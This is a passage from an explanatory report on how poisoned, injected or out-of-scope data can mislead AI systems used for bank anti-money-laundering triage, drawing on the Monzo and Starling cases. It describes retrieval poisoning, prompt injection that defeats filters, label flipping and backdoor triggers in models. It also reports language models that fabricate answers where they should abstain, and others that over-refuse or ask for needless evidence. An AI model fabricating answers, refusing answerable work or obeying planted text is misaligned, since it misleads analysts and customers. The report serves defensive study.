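*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis on the UK's official building guidance, measured both steps. The subject is far from banking, but the guidance resembles a compliance manual, with numbered provisions, exact values and frequent amendments. It is also easy to check whether an answer is correct when the question is about, for example, the minimum width of an escape stair.

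He wrote 150 questions, registered the hypotheses before the first attack and then added up to five false passages for each question. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, gave the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). The search retrieved the false text every time, even when there was only one passage, so most of the resistance came from how the model handled conflicting evidence.

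Extra passages raised the success rate in this experiment, but an attacker may not need them. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that a single injected passage reproduced most of the successful attacks in its tests. A rule that accepts a fact only when several passages from different people agree might help against such single-passage attacks.

The 22% figure also excludes some of the damage. He planted fake notices of amendments to the regulations, and the system repeated them in all 18 answers tested, often alongside a value that was still correct. Poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3 points, so readers could not detect the errors from the tone.

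He then tested three defences in every combination. The first admitted text passages only from documents on an approved list. The second checked the network of entities and relationships that this system, LightRAG, builds from its documents. The third checked whether the cited passages supported each answer. Every combination that included the citation check met the target for stopping attacks, but did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. The check also lowered accuracy on clean data by up to 74 points. A compliance department that saw only the low attack success rate might buy a system that answers few questions.

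The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration, although a variant lost 32 points. Approval isn't based on content, so the list admits a false document that someone has approved and excludes a genuine amendment that nobody has registered. But when He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 measurable cases, through descriptions in the network that carried no record of their source. Poisoned text could reach the model the same way. For this reason, He recommends checking and logging documents before the system indexes them, since their content may already have spread by the time of a search.

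These results come from one system and one language model, and the loss of accuracy could be quite different elsewhere. An approved list is still sensible for a bank's store of rules and procedures, because the bank decides what goes in. It can't work the same way for customer files, because outsiders supply most of the documents. There, the bank can restrict each search to the relevant customer's files, so that the system can't use the importer's false letter to answer a question about somebody else.

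### Monzo and the addresses that nobody checked

Data can be contaminated without an AI system or a clever attacker. In July 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, fined the online bank Monzo £21,091,300 for weak controls against financial crime. One of the many failings described in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) concerns customers' addresses between October 2018 and August 2020.

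Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK. New customers had to send a video selfie, which Monzo compared with their identity document. For almost all of that period, they didn't have to pass a separate check of their name, date of birth and address against credit reference agency records. Monzo's software required a UK postcode, but without that check it accepted customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. Others used PO boxes, or foreign addresses with a UK postcode added.

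Monzo dropped the address check in early 2019 because it concluded that failure wasn't a reliable sign of criminality. About 20% of its existing current account customers had failed the check, but so had 47% of the customers it considered higher risk. If both figures describe the same population, a customer who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group (0.47 / 0.20 = 2.35), so failure was a weak signal on its own but still had some value.

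Monzo had also judged the check by the wrong purpose. It was meant to establish where customers lived, and the bank's whole risk assessment assumed that they lived in the UK. In May 2020 Monzo had to tell the FCA that it doubted its count of UK customers. It restored address verification that July.

The FCA notes that the missing check didn't contradict the guidance on money-laundering rules at the time, and the fine also covers more than 33,000 accounts that Monzo later opened in breach of restrictions. The fine therefore can't be read as the penalty for bad addresses alone. The case shows that a field can pass every automated format check while its content is absurd, and that the error can then end up in a report to the regulator. A language model summarising one of those customer files would have worked from the same bad address.

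### Limiting what the model reads

The easiest control is to leave out text the model doesn't need. For the question about groceries, it needs amounts, dates and shops, but not the messages that strangers attached to incoming transfers. Alert triage is harder because the reference text may be the only stated reason for a payment, but the bank can still pass on the references for the payments in the alert and omit those from the rest of the account's history. David C relays a rule from two software developers for agents that must read a stranger's text: the model's privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it.

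The remaining text needs cleaning, or normalisation. A program can remove invisible characters and convert variant forms of a letter to a standard one. For PDFs, it can also compare the text inside the file with what character-recognition software reads from an image of the page, which would expose white text on a white background. A bank with international customers needs to take care here, because correct Persian spelling uses a zero-width character that this cleaning could remove. Standard Unicode normalisation also leaves the identical-looking Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" as different characters. The bank should therefore keep the original beside the cleaned version, especially for names that it will screen against sanctions lists.

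Extraction into fixed fields restricts the text further. One component reads the supplier's invoice and fills in a form with the supplier's name, invoice number, date, amount and currency. Ordinary code checks that the date is a date and the amount is a number, and the triage agent sees only the form. An instruction won't fit in a date field but may fit in a name field, so name fields need limits on length and characters. In Positive Security's tests, the hostile code was delivered as a payee's name. If the component that fills in the form is a language model, a hidden instruction could still make it enter the wrong amount. These checks also won't catch a forged invoice whose false values are in the correct format.

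Each item should also carry its provenance, a record of where it came from and what has changed it. The system can pass this information to the model, for example by marking a passage as the customer's own words. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markings as useful engineering but not a "hard security boundary", which is consistent with what Ye and colleagues found about tags.

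Defences can become much less effective when an attacker adapts to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's restrictions. One defence added special markers to distinguish trusted text, and another repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a fixed collection of known examples succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences. A program that searched for wordings to beat each one succeeded more than 95% of the time.

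Provenance is a more dependable safeguard when ordinary code, rather than the model, acts on it. For example, the case system could keep an alert open if the only evidence in the note comes from the importer's own documents. Because code applies this rule, persuasive wording in a letter would not affect whether it is applied.

The next control for data feeds is authentication. A digital signature shows who sent a file and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender had the facts right. Checking the facts requires reconciliation, which means comparing incoming data with an independent source or an expected total. The bank might check an ownership claim against a company register, or reject a daily file with half the usual number of records. Monzo's abandoned address check was a form of reconciliation, and many of the 20% who failed it were probably honest people who had recently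 moved. A mismatch is therefore a better reason to ask a question than to refuse an account.

### Filters and the base-rate problem

A filter is a program, often a small language model, that labels each piece of text as safe or suspicious. It's easy to add to an existing system, but the high accuracy figures vendors quote can mislead because hostile items are rare.

Suppose the bank processes 100,000 payment references and documents in a month, and 10 of them are hostile. The filter catches 90% of hostile items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

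hostile items caught = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Of the roughly 1,009 flagged items, 9 are hostile, fewer than one in a hundred. Reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about fifty hours, and an analyst who has seen a hundred harmless references in a row may well approve the next one without checking it properly. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. The number of hostile items is invented, and no bank knows its true figure, but any small number would give a similar result.

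The calculation also assumes that the filter keeps catching 90% of hostile items. Nasr and colleagues tested four commercial or openly available detectors with a program that received the detector's score after each attempt and reworded the attack. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. People did at least as well in a competition the researchers ran, where over 500 participants produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. If adaptation cut the bank's catch rate to 10%, the filter would find one hostile item among the same thousand false alarms.

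Real attackers will probably learn more slowly than the researchers' program did, because they won't see the filter's score and each attempt leaves a record. But anyone can download some of these detectors and practise against them in private, so secrecy protects a filter no better than it protects a scoring model.

Later tests gave mixed results. One part of *Prevented is Not Protected* paired genuine passages with injected ones, and no detector set to a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% caught any of 18 successful poisonings. But in He's test, an attacker who knew about the defences gained nothing by adapting to them. That may be because an approved list ignores wording, so cleverer phrasing doesn't help. Lists of forbidden phrases do depend on wording, and David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

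Filters still stop careless attacks, and Nasr and colleagues recommend them as a limited part of a broader defence. They are more useful if a flag triggers a quicker step than human review. For instance, the bank could withhold the flagged reference text from the agent and let it assess the payment from the amounts, dates and parties. About a thousand harmless payments a month would lose a line of context, which matters much less than losing fifty hours of an analyst's time. If the agent then can't explain the payment, the alert goes to an analyst, who can read the original text without following any instructions in it.

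## Contaminated training data and reference lists

The controls described so far protect the triage agent while it reads. They do not protect the sanctions list that the bank checks every customer against, or the scoring model that raised Monday's alert, because the bank trained that model months earlier on past cases. A bad training set or list affects every customer until somebody fixes it, and nothing in an individual case file looks wrong.

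### Four ways to poison a scoring model

The bank's training set is a table with one row for each past payment or alert. Most columns hold facts, called features, such as the share of incoming money that leaves within two days. The last column holds the label, "suspicious" or "cleared". Poisoning a scoring model means tampering with this table.

Label poisoning changes only the labels in the training data. If someone marks laundering cases as cleared, the trained model gives similar cases low scores. Analysts who close alerts, staff who run the case database, and outside firms that label old cases for the bank can all do this. An analyst who rushes through alerts to meet a target and clears laundering cases by mistake has the same effect.

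Feature poisoning changes the input values in the training data but not the labels. For example, a data engineer could edit the program that calculates the two-day share so that it ignores transfers in dollars. Many laundering cases would then show a low value in that column, and the model would learn to give it less weight. Zeng and colleagues note that an attacker needs access to the data before it reaches the model, so the plausible culprits are engineers and data suppliers. Software bugs probably cause such errors more often than attackers do.

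Inserted examples are extra rows, which customers can create by making payments. They don't control the label, so they have to behave in a way that leads the bank to record the row as normal. The importer might pass money on just slowly enough to avoid an alert, then speed up a little after each quarterly retraining. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which a few hostile rows per round of retraining raised the error rate to 0.73% after ten rounds and 30% after fifteen. The experiment used artificial data with two features, so the timetable may not apply to a bank.

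A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's answer but leaves it working normally on everything else. The attacker has to get the pattern into the training data and later into a live case. An insider could do both, and so could a company that trains the model or supplies some of its data columns. A customer acting alone would struggle, because the bank assigns the labels.

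Studies differ on how much outsiders can influence a model by inserting examples. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that banks process so many transactions each day that even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly add enough to have an effect. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated such an attack on several fraud detectors, using two sets of real bank transactions with synthetic frauds added. The simulated thief had taken over customers' accounts and made transfers that imitated each victim's habits. Transfers that went undetected entered the next training set as legitimate, which allowed the thief to take larger sums.

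A thief who knew everything about the detector stole up to a million euros from thirty victims without being detected. When the thief had partial or no knowledge, the detectors caught 55% to 91% of the attacks, but the average loss was still about €42,000 to €388,000. The argument about volume seems right for the model as a whole, but the thief only had to change how the model scored a few customers. Launderers may find this even easier because they own the account, so no victim will complain and get the label corrected.

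Banks often clean training data by removing unusual rows, which doesn't help when the hostile rows imitate normal behaviour. Paladini and colleagues instead trained fraud detectors on artificial frauds, made by altering legitimate transactions. In most cases where the thief had limited knowledge, this cut the average loss by 32% to 96%, and sometimes stopped the attack completely. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model, and a compliance team would need time to handle them.

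### Two measured attacks on financial models

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested label poisoning on 1,000,000 insurance claims. They flipped 5% of the labels and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The share of frauds it caught fell from 88% to 47%.

Zeng and colleagues cite this drop as confirmation that random label changes can cause severe errors, but Kure and colleagues' original results are inconsistent. A model that catches 47% of frauds and wrongly flags 2.8% of honest claims would have the reported accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of all claims were fraudulent. With the same two rates, the reported precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent) of 38% implies that about 3.5% of claims are fraudulent. Kure and colleagues also don't make clear whether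 they flipped only fraud labels or both kinds. They describe altering the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test may have marked some correct answers as wrong. A drop is believable, but the 47% figure is too unreliable for a bank to use in a risk assessment.

The evidence for hidden triggers is better. In *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) studied vertical federated learning, which firms use to train a model together without showing each other their data. Using about 108,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub, two parties trained a model to predict which borrowers would default. One party held 41 columns and the labels. The other, the attacker, held 42 columns about the same borrowers and never saw a label.

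During one pass through the training data, the attacker added a fixed pattern of changes to its own columns in every row. When the attacker later added the same pattern to the data of borrowers who would default, the model classed 99.49% of them as safe. The attack didn't cause all of those errors, because a clean model already misclassified 32% of defaulters. On ordinary data, the poisoned model performed about as well as the clean one. Its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks bad borrowers above good ones and has a maximum of 100, was 96.26, compared with 96.24 for the clean model.

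Chen and colleagues also tried a cruder attack, in which the attacker could change labels. They put a pattern of random noise into 862 training rows, 1% of the total, and labelled them all as safe. The success rate was 85.90%. Only 68 of those rows were originally defaults, so the attack changed 68 of 86,291 labels.

These attackers were unusually well placed because nobody else could see their columns, which let them make large changes, and because they were still supplying data when the model made its decisions. A bank that can inspect a column of data it buys is better protected, since it can reject values outside a plausible range. The result applies most directly to banks that train a shared model to detect money laundering without pooling their data.

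### Why rare labels are fragile

Those 68 labels were enough because defaults were uncommon, and confirmed laundering is much rarer. Suppose the bank's training table has 1,000,000 transactions, of which investigators have confirmed 1,000 as suspicious. Someone changes 100 of those labels to "cleared":

share of all labels changed = 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%

share of suspicious labels changed = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

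If 100 of the 1,000 laundering cases in a training set of one million records are mislabelled as legitimate, a data-quality report would still show that 99.99% of the labels were correct, but the model would lose a tenth of its examples of laundering. The loss is worse if the 100 cases resemble one another, because they may be most of the examples of one laundering method.

Random mistakes do much less harm in this direction. If a clerk changed 100 labels at random, an average of 0.1 of them would belong to suspicious cases. The dangerous accidents have a common cause that affects suspicious cases in particular, such as a team clearing a backlog by closing every alert from one branch.

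Ordinary transactions mislabelled as suspicious can outnumber the genuine cases. If a faulty import marked 1% of the ordinary transactions as suspicious, it would add 9,990 false examples to the 1,000 true ones, and 91% of the "suspicious" rows would be wrong. A bank should therefore report label errors separately for each class, and preferably for each type of laundering too.

### Triggers in language models

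Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents planted a trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), however much clean data there was. An attacker did not need to poison a certain share of the training data, so larger data sets did not make these models safer.

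Other research has found that clean data helps. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data on which answers people prefer failed to plant a trigger that worked everywhere. The paper's own experiments, published in November 2026, show that clean data can also make the poison work.

In one experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had produced for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

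The likely reason is that the 5,000 lists on their own don't show what the German habit goes with. It could be the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael, and training mostly attaches it to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit, which leaves only the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the strength of the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 1:

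strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

*p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attaching the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *p* = 5,000 and *q* = 1, the strength is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. These results are close to the paper's measurements, but the paper presents the constants as illustrative and the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

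The effect disappeared when the team removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the clean lists with unrelated instructions. It appeared in other settings, including a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to language models. The team tested only small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and didn't test the original training of a model.

### What this means for a bank that buys its model

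A bank that buys a language model can't inspect the data behind it, and the 250-document result means that a large training set doesn't make the model safe. But the result is weak evidence of a threat to alert triage. An attacker would have to plant a trigger that survived the vendor's later training and changed decisions about alerts, then get that trigger into a document the agent reads. Anyone who can get text into such a document could try an ordinary prompt injection instead, which is far less work.

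The findings of Clarke and colleagues are more relevant to a bank that fine-tunes a bought model, which means training it further on the bank's own examples. Suppose the bank combines 5,000 case notes from one vendor's drafting tool, each with the vendor's standard header, with 50,000 notes that analysts wrote. The model might learn to copy the faults in the vendor's notes whenever that header appears, even if those notes passed a test on their own and no attacker was involved.

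Removing or standardising such markings before mixing the data is a possible remedy, although Clarke and colleagues haven't tested it. The bank still needs to know where each note came from, so it should keep the source in a separate record, outside the training text.

When an institution buys a scoring model, the model's training labels usually come from other institutions' cases. The buyer can't find out how many of those cases were confirmed as suspicious, or who closed the rest, unless the vendor provides that information.

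### Checking the training data and the new model

Data lineage is a record of where training data came from and how it changed. For each row, the bank records the source system, the person who set the label, the date and the programs that changed anything. If the bank later discovers that an analyst was closing alerts for a bribe, it can remove the rows that analyst labelled and retrain the model. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide to securing AI development, also recommends storing a hash of each entry, which is a short code that changes if the entry changes. But lineage can't detect a label that was wrong when an authorised analyst entered it, or a genuine payment that a customer made to mislead the next model.

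Separating authority over labels makes deliberate tampering harder. The data team can read labels but not edit them, and any bulk change needs a second person's approval. OWASP recommends storing training data in restricted areas, since some engineers need to use it but shouldn't be able to alter it. These controls don't catch mistakes that everyone shares. If the bank's policy wrongly clears a certain kind of payment, the reviewer will apply the same policy and agree with the label.

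A fixed, trusted test set contains cases that experienced investigators have rechecked, and the model's developers can't change it or train on it. It would expose the damage from crude label flipping, provided the test labels are clean. It can't reveal a trigger that none of its cases contains, as the unchanged AUC in the lending experiment showed. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) presents poisoned transaction models designed to give exactly the expected answers on the sample used to check them. Keeping the test cases secret makes this attack harder. The cases also become outdated, so the bank needs to add new ones while keeping the old ones for comparison.

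Before release, the bank should also run the new model and the previous one on the same customers, because an average can hide a failure on one type of case. Suppose the test set has 200 suspicious cases, 8 of which are importers that pass money on quickly. The old model catches 180 cases, including 7 of those 8. Someone has relabelled all the training examples of that method as legitimate, so the new model catches 174 cases, including only 1 of the 8. The detection rate has fallen from 90% to 87%, which the bank might put down to ordinary variation. But if it lists the customers whose scores fell most, it will find the importers near the top.

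This comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share, and it's poor at finding slow changes because each model differs only slightly from the last. It would help to also compare the new model with one from a year or two ago.

Vendor evidence matters most when the bank can't see the training data. It should state where the data and labels came from and what the vendor tested, and include digital signatures for the delivered files. OWASP points out that a signature has to cover the settings and supporting files as well as the model, since a change to any of them can alter the model's behaviour. If the vendor unknowingly trained on poisoned data, the signatures and documents won't reveal this, so the bank still needs its own test set.

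### Reference lists and the Starling case

Reference data needs the same protection, because a missing or altered entry makes a sound model produce wrong results. If someone deletes a person from the bank's copy of the sanctions list, even a perfect matching program will clear that person every time. A wrong birth year is less obvious, because the program still finds the name but an analyst then dismisses the match.

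In September 2024 the FCA fined Starling, a UK online bank, £28,959,426. From July 2017, a misconfiguration left most of the people on the UK sanctions list out of Starling's screening of individual customers. The system compared customers only with listed people who had UK citizenship or residency, who made up 39 of 3,088 (1.3%). People with UK ties are more likely to apply to a UK bank, so the system probably missed less than 98.7% of the risk, but at least one sanctioned person opened an account.

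Starling discovered the problem in January 2023, when a review found that the system had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers since the previous July. After correcting the configuration, Starling rescreened 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts, roughly 14 per thousand. Seven months without an alert should have been noticed, but the bank wasn't tracking alert numbers and had no record of ever testing the configuration.

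In March 2021 the FCA warned Starling that it was screening customers only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to its own policy. Starling had accepted the risk that a sanctioned person might move to the UK without the authorities noticing. The misconfiguration appears to have been accidental, but it is harder to excuse Starling for leaving it in place for nearly two years after the warning.

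The fine also covers 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers despite a restriction. Some of these accounts went to 294 people whom Starling had expelled over financial crime concerns. The control that should have kept them out had also failed to update correctly.

### Counting entries and planting test names

A completeness count compares the number of entries in the bank's system with the number on the official list. The bank has to count the entries that the program compares with customers. The FCA's notice describes a fault in the matching, so Starling may have loaded all 3,088 people and then ignored most of them, which a count of the loaded file would have missed.

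Comparing entry counts won't reveal an altered entry, or a deletion offset by a false addition. Comparing hashes of every entry with those from the official list would catch both. Neither method helps if the official list is wrong.

Starling's remedies included tracking alert volumes, version control for its lists and regular tests of the configuration. Tracking alert volumes reveals only changes, and Starling's fault dated from the year it introduced its screening. Low numbers would therefore have looked normal against the bank's own history until the alerts stopped altogether.

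Planted test names avoid that problem. The bank creates dummy customers with the names of listed people and checks that each one triggers an alert. At Starling, a single name chosen at random from the list would have had about a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault.

The method is much weaker against small gaps. If 1% of the entries are missing, fifty random test names have a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, chance of revealing the gap. If one person out of 3,088 is missing, the chance is 1.6%. An insider who knows the test names can also avoid deleting those entries, so the bank should change the names often and not rely on them to find a targeted deletion. It also needs to keep the dummy customers out of the training table, or the next scoring model will be trained on them.

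## Data outside the system's tested scope

Accurate data can also lead to a wrong decision if it falls outside the system's scope, as the genuine company extract in Georgian did. A system's scope is the range of inputs, sources, places and purposes for which the bank has tested and approved it.

### Four ways to leave the scope

Some data is unlike anything in the tests. Suppose most payments took a day or more to arrive when the bank trained the model that scored the importer, and instant transfers then became common. Money now leaves everyone's accounts faster, so a high share leaving within two days is weaker evidence of laundering than it was. Every payment record is correct, but the model gives too many honest customers a high score. FINOS calls this drift and warns that models lose predictive power when the statistical properties of their inputs change.

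Other data comes from a country or legal regime that the tests didn't cover. An analyst in the bank's Dublin office might ask a language model, in English, which cash transactions the bank has to report. US banks must report those above $10,000, and the model could state that rule without saying it is American. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven models on 60 short prompts about public rules, such as unemployment insurance, that didn't name a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied US rules in 74.5% of responses to English prompts, and Chinese rules in 53.3% of responses to the same prompts in Chinese. The prompt's language shifted all seven models in the same direction, whether a US or a Chinese company developed them.

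Without that instruction, the models more often compared several countries or kept to general principles. Compliance software may not allow either kind of answer, because a case form usually has one box for the applicable rule. But the prompts were only a few words long, and a question with a customer file attached would give a model more context.

Staff can also use a system for an unapproved purpose. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use* attributes this mostly to overconfidence in what AI can do. In one of its hypothetical cases, staff draft regulatory filings with a tool meant for summarising internal reports. In this bank, an investigator in a hurry might paste the agent's half-page note into a suspicious activity report. The bank tested those notes as advice to an analyst who can open the customer's file, but the authorities who receive the report can't open it.

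A system can go beyond its purpose without any change in how staff use it. FINOS lists this separately as a scope boundary violation, with the example of a customer service system that gives investment advice when its licence covers only general account information. The triage agent would do something similar if its note assured the analyst that the importer's ownership structure was legal under Georgian tax law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, also addresses lists of permitted uses. Such a list restrains staff but won't stop the agent from writing that assurance.

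Finally, expected data may be missing. If the importer's payments never reach the scoring model, the model raises no alert, the account looks quiet, and there is no strange input for anyone to spot.

### Why models answer anyway

A scoring model turns any row of numbers into a score. In the toy formula that gave the importer 0.62, the share of money leaving within two days was 0.9. If a new data feed sends percentages, the same value arrives as 90, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. Then z rises from 0.5 to 267.8, and the score is 1 to more than a hundred decimal places, indicating near-total certainty.

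A language model can write "I don't know", but often doesn't. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with questions based on US court opinions. Each question showed a passage that cited an earlier case and asked the model to pick the ruling the case was cited for. Demir replaced the correct ruling with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, and added the option "none of these" to all of them. When the correct ruling was missing, six language models still picked one of the others 38% to 86% of the time.

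Demir ran most of these models at their lowest reasoning setting, and several were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models might do better. But more reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average.

Demir favours an explanation by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that training and tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one mark for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess among five options then earns 0.2 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If the test deducted a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, the guess would earn 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 marks on average, the same as abstaining.

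A model that copes well with messy input may also be less likely to abstain when it lacks the information to answer. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models financial questions with bad wording or with degraded, irrelevant or empty documents. The most robust model, o3-mini, fabricated information in 41% of the cases tested. That model is now old, but banks still want software that can read a customer's blurry scan, and software that fills in missing text could also invent a shareholder.

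Models sometimes ask for more evidence when a human reviewer would proceed. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FinRiskAtlas*, reconstructed 680 decision points from 104 real financial risk reviews. At each one, a model could proceed or ask for more evidence, and the researchers compared its choice with the human reviewer's. All 32 model configurations in the comparison matched the reviewers' requests for evidence more often than their decisions to proceed, with a median gap of 46 percentage points. The reviewers' choices weren't necessarily the best ones, but a bank that used these models could end up asking customers too many questions.

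The two experiments' results may differ because Demir replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, whereas a reviewer's file can have an obvious gap. If so, missing evidence should worry a bank most when something similar is available, such as the registration papers of a company with almost the same name.

Training can make a model abstain more often. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering model for banks, trained on a set of examples in which 22% had no answer in the documents supplied. The model's rate of "I don't know" answers rose from 4.3% to 12%, compared with 20.2% for GPT-4.1, which the researchers considered excessive. When they raised the share of unanswerable examples above 26%, the model refused too many questions that it could have answered. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells banking software. Their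 combined measure of correct and missed answers was slightly better before the training (0.964) than after it (0.936), so the higher abstention rate doesn't prove that the system is better.

An abstention is more useful if it identifies what is missing. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed essential facts from financial exam questions and made "none of the above" the correct answer. On the English questions, the open model GPT-OSS-120B chose that answer 89% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 96 out of 100, but its explanation identified the missing fact only 21% of the time. An analyst who relied on an explanation that missed the fact might ask the importer for the wrong document.

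### Rules first, then distance and confidence

Fixed rules are the cheapest way to detect out-of-scope data. Before the agent reads an item, ordinary code can check several things:

- Format: the file contains readable text, and a value that should be a share lies between 0 and 1.
- Language: the document is in English or German.
- Date: the company extract is recent, and any rule that the agent will apply was in force on the day of the payment.
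- Product: the tests included this type of account.
- Jurisdiction: the tests covered every country involved in the payment.

The countries should come from the customer's file and the payment record, since Wang and Suresh's results show how much language can mislead. Rules like these would have caught the Georgian extract and the value of 90, but they catch only the differences that somebody anticipated, and none of the five would catch the growth of instant payments.

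Measuring how far a new case lies from the most similar past cases can reveal differences that nobody listed. The program first puts the columns on a common scale, so that amounts in euros don't outweigh shares between 0 and 1. For text, it can compare the lists of numbers that a retrieval store already uses to represent meaning. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging such distances to find inputs unlike a system's everyday queries, but doesn't measure how well this works. The method would probably do little to flag the question from Dublin, which reads almost exactly like one from New York.

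Searches can also reveal missing evidence, but a search by similarity returns the nearest passages even when none of them contains the answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the necessary passages from three general question sets and compared two search methods. Agents that used a conventional mix of searches refused to answer 77% of the time and invented answers 12.8% of the time. Agents that had to state which words a passage must contain refused 83% of the time and invented answers 8.3% of the time. The paper attributes the improvement to searches that visibly fail, which give the agent a clearer sign that the evidence is missing.

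Confidence measures use the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Demir also tested four decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Given one question with a correct ruling and one without, these models assigned a higher probability to "none of these" on the question without one 73% to 89% of the time. The most cautious model, Jev, picked a ruling in 30% of cases where none was correct, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions it could have answered. Demir cites another study in which Jev's confidence stayed high when it had no relevant information.

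Two models can check each other. When Demir accepted an answer from the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 per hundred questions. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person had to look at a question although the correct ruling was there, rose from 3.0 to 12.7. If a wrong citation costs five times as much as an unnecessary review, the total per hundred questions is:

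Gemini alone: 5 × 18.4 + 3.0 = 95.0

with the agreement check: 5 × 9.4 + 12.7 = 59.7

If the two errors are weighted equally, the totals are 21.4 and 22.1, so the check isn't worth having. The factor of five is illustrative, and Demir knows of no measured value for legal work. A bank would have to choose its own factor, and wrongly closing a money-laundering alert is probably as bad as many unnecessary reviews.

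### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

To interpret a distance of 3.7, the bank needs to know how often ordinary cases score at least that high. It can estimate this with conformal p-values, which compare the new case with a reference set of past cases that the bank knows were in scope and kept out of training.

Suppose the reference set has 999 cases, and 4 of them are at least as unusual as the importer's new alert. Then:

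p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005

The bank adds one to both numbers because it counts the new case as part of the group. If the new case is ordinary, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less. A bank with a 1% threshold would therefore abstain on this alert and send it to an analyst.

With 20,000 in-scope alerts a month, that threshold produces about 200 unnecessary reviews (20,000 × 0.01), which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. The 1% is an average over all the reference sets the bank might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 cases, the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%, which means 140 or 260 reviews a month. About 10,000 reference cases would narrow that range to roughly 180 to 220.

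The method controls only false alarms. How many out-of-scope cases the bank catches depends on whether the distance measure responds to the relevant difference. A p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean that the alert has a 0.5% chance of being in scope.

The false-alarm rate can also vary widely between groups. If customers who trade with Central Asia, for example, produce a twentieth of the alerts, an overall rate of 1% could mean 10% for them and about 0.5% for everyone else. A separate reference set for each large group would fix this, if the bank has enough cases.

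The 1% false-alarm rate relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the 999 old cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change such as the arrival of instant payments breaks this assumption, because new cases then differ systematically from old ones. The false-alarm rate may rise well above 1% until the bank updates the reference set.

Launderers deliberately break the assumption that a new payment is like a random draw from the bank's past cases. They can repeat the kinds of payments that have passed without questions, so their payments may look more ordinary than most honest ones. The 1% guarantee for honest customers can still hold, but it offers no protection against someone who stays close to normal behaviour. If the bank refreshes its reference set with recent cases, a patient customer can also gradually shift what counts as normal, much as slow poisoning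 shifts a scoring model.

### Abstention as a target

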